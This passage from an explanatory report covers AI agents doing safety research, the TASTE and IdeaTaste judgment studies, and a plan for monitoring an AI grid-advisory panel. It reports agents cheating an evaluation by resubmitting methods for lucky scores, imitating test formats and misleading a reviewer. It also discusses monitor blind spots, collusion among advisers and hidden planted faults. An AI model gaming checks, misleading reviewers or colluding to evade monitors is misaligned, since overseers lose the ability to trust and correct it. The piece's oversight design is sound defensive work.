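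A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as involving cheating. In most cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Other agents had imitated the format of a test or tried to mislead the reviewer. The monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so Goel and colleagues' results suggest that it may have missed some cheating. The operating system also blocked the agents from accessing the hidden test, which was a stronger safeguard because it did not depend on anyone's judgment.

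In a smaller trial, the agents used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten habits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This suggests that a weaker system can help correct a stronger one, at least for faults that people already know how to measure.

### Judging what is worth doing

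People still had to choose the ten habits and decide what counted as improvement. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested whether AI models could take over part of that work. Ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by AI, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test, published in August 2026, consists of 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was confident that one was clearly better.

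The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Other researchers' scores agreed with the preference an estimated 77% of the time. A model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60% on a test of this length, so the best result was barely above chance, and every other model's score fell within that range.

Some of the models' errors were unrelated to the quality of the research. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

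The test has no independent answer key, so it measures agreement with experienced people, as Baig and colleagues acknowledge. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. The 77% figure applies only to pairs selected for clear preferences. The researchers had first scored the proposals at about one every six minutes, and a reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The low scores are good evidence that models cannot yet stand in for these researchers, but weaker evidence that the models judge research badly.

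### Does measurement explain the difference?

Together, these studies suggest that AI agents do better when they can measure success than when they have to judge what matters. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that people can delegate tasks with an easily verified score, even to systems they don't trust, while deciding for themselves which scores are worth improving.

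However, designing a good study takes judgment, and there is evidence that AI can do it, so AI is not confined to tasks with a simple score. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, although the models mostly fail to choose better questions. Hall and Myers also mention wider analyses in which AI systems now exceed a human expert baseline at directing experiments.

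*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by six models with papers that researchers published the following year. The models took up much the same problems and methods as people did, but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals lower, especially on their chance of success. The proposals that resembled no human paper received the worst ratings, which suggests that the models did not differ from people by having better ideas.

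These results conflict on which kind of judgment AI lacks, partly because the studies used different standards. Models are also improving quickly, so they may soon have good judgment. For a ministry, the more lasting difference is whether it can find out that the AI was wrong. Even when it can, someone has to check. Sepsis cases, for example, were easy to count, but the teams often never tested the finished program.

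### Dividing the work on the grid panel

The ministry could divide the work of overseeing the panel and the company's model according to how people can check each task.

| Task | How people can check it | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the model's instructions with the limits of each power line | Recalculate any case | Ordinary software, with AI to investigate alarms |
| Matching the advisers' claims to the documents they cite | Open the document | AI |
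| Searching maintenance records for faults | Plant faults and reread a sample | AI, with regular tests |
| Looking for collusion in the advisers' records | Plant known signs, though these reveal little about motives | AI for a first reading, people for the conclusions |
| Choosing which dangers to look for and how much risk to accept | No answer key exists | People, with suggestions from the panel |

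The ministry should choose a monitor whose mistakes overlap as little as possible with those of the advisers, which rules out a copy of any of them. Engineers should write the faults planted to test the monitor themselves, change them often and keep them out of any document the monitor can read. They also need the original records, because a monitor's summary can't show what it left out.

This would leave a manageable amount of reading. Suppose the monitor goes through 20,000 records a month and flags 100. At 15 minutes each, engineers would need 75 hours to read all of those and a random 200 of the rest, about half of one engineer's month. If they found nothing wrong in the 200, there could still be almost 300 problems among the records the monitor had passed. They should therefore read more of the records where a missed problem could black out a city, such as those from the hottest days.

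One named engineer should be responsible for the safety of the whole system, including any part that no monitor was assigned to check. That engineer needs the authority to disconnect the company's model without waiting for the monitor to agree.
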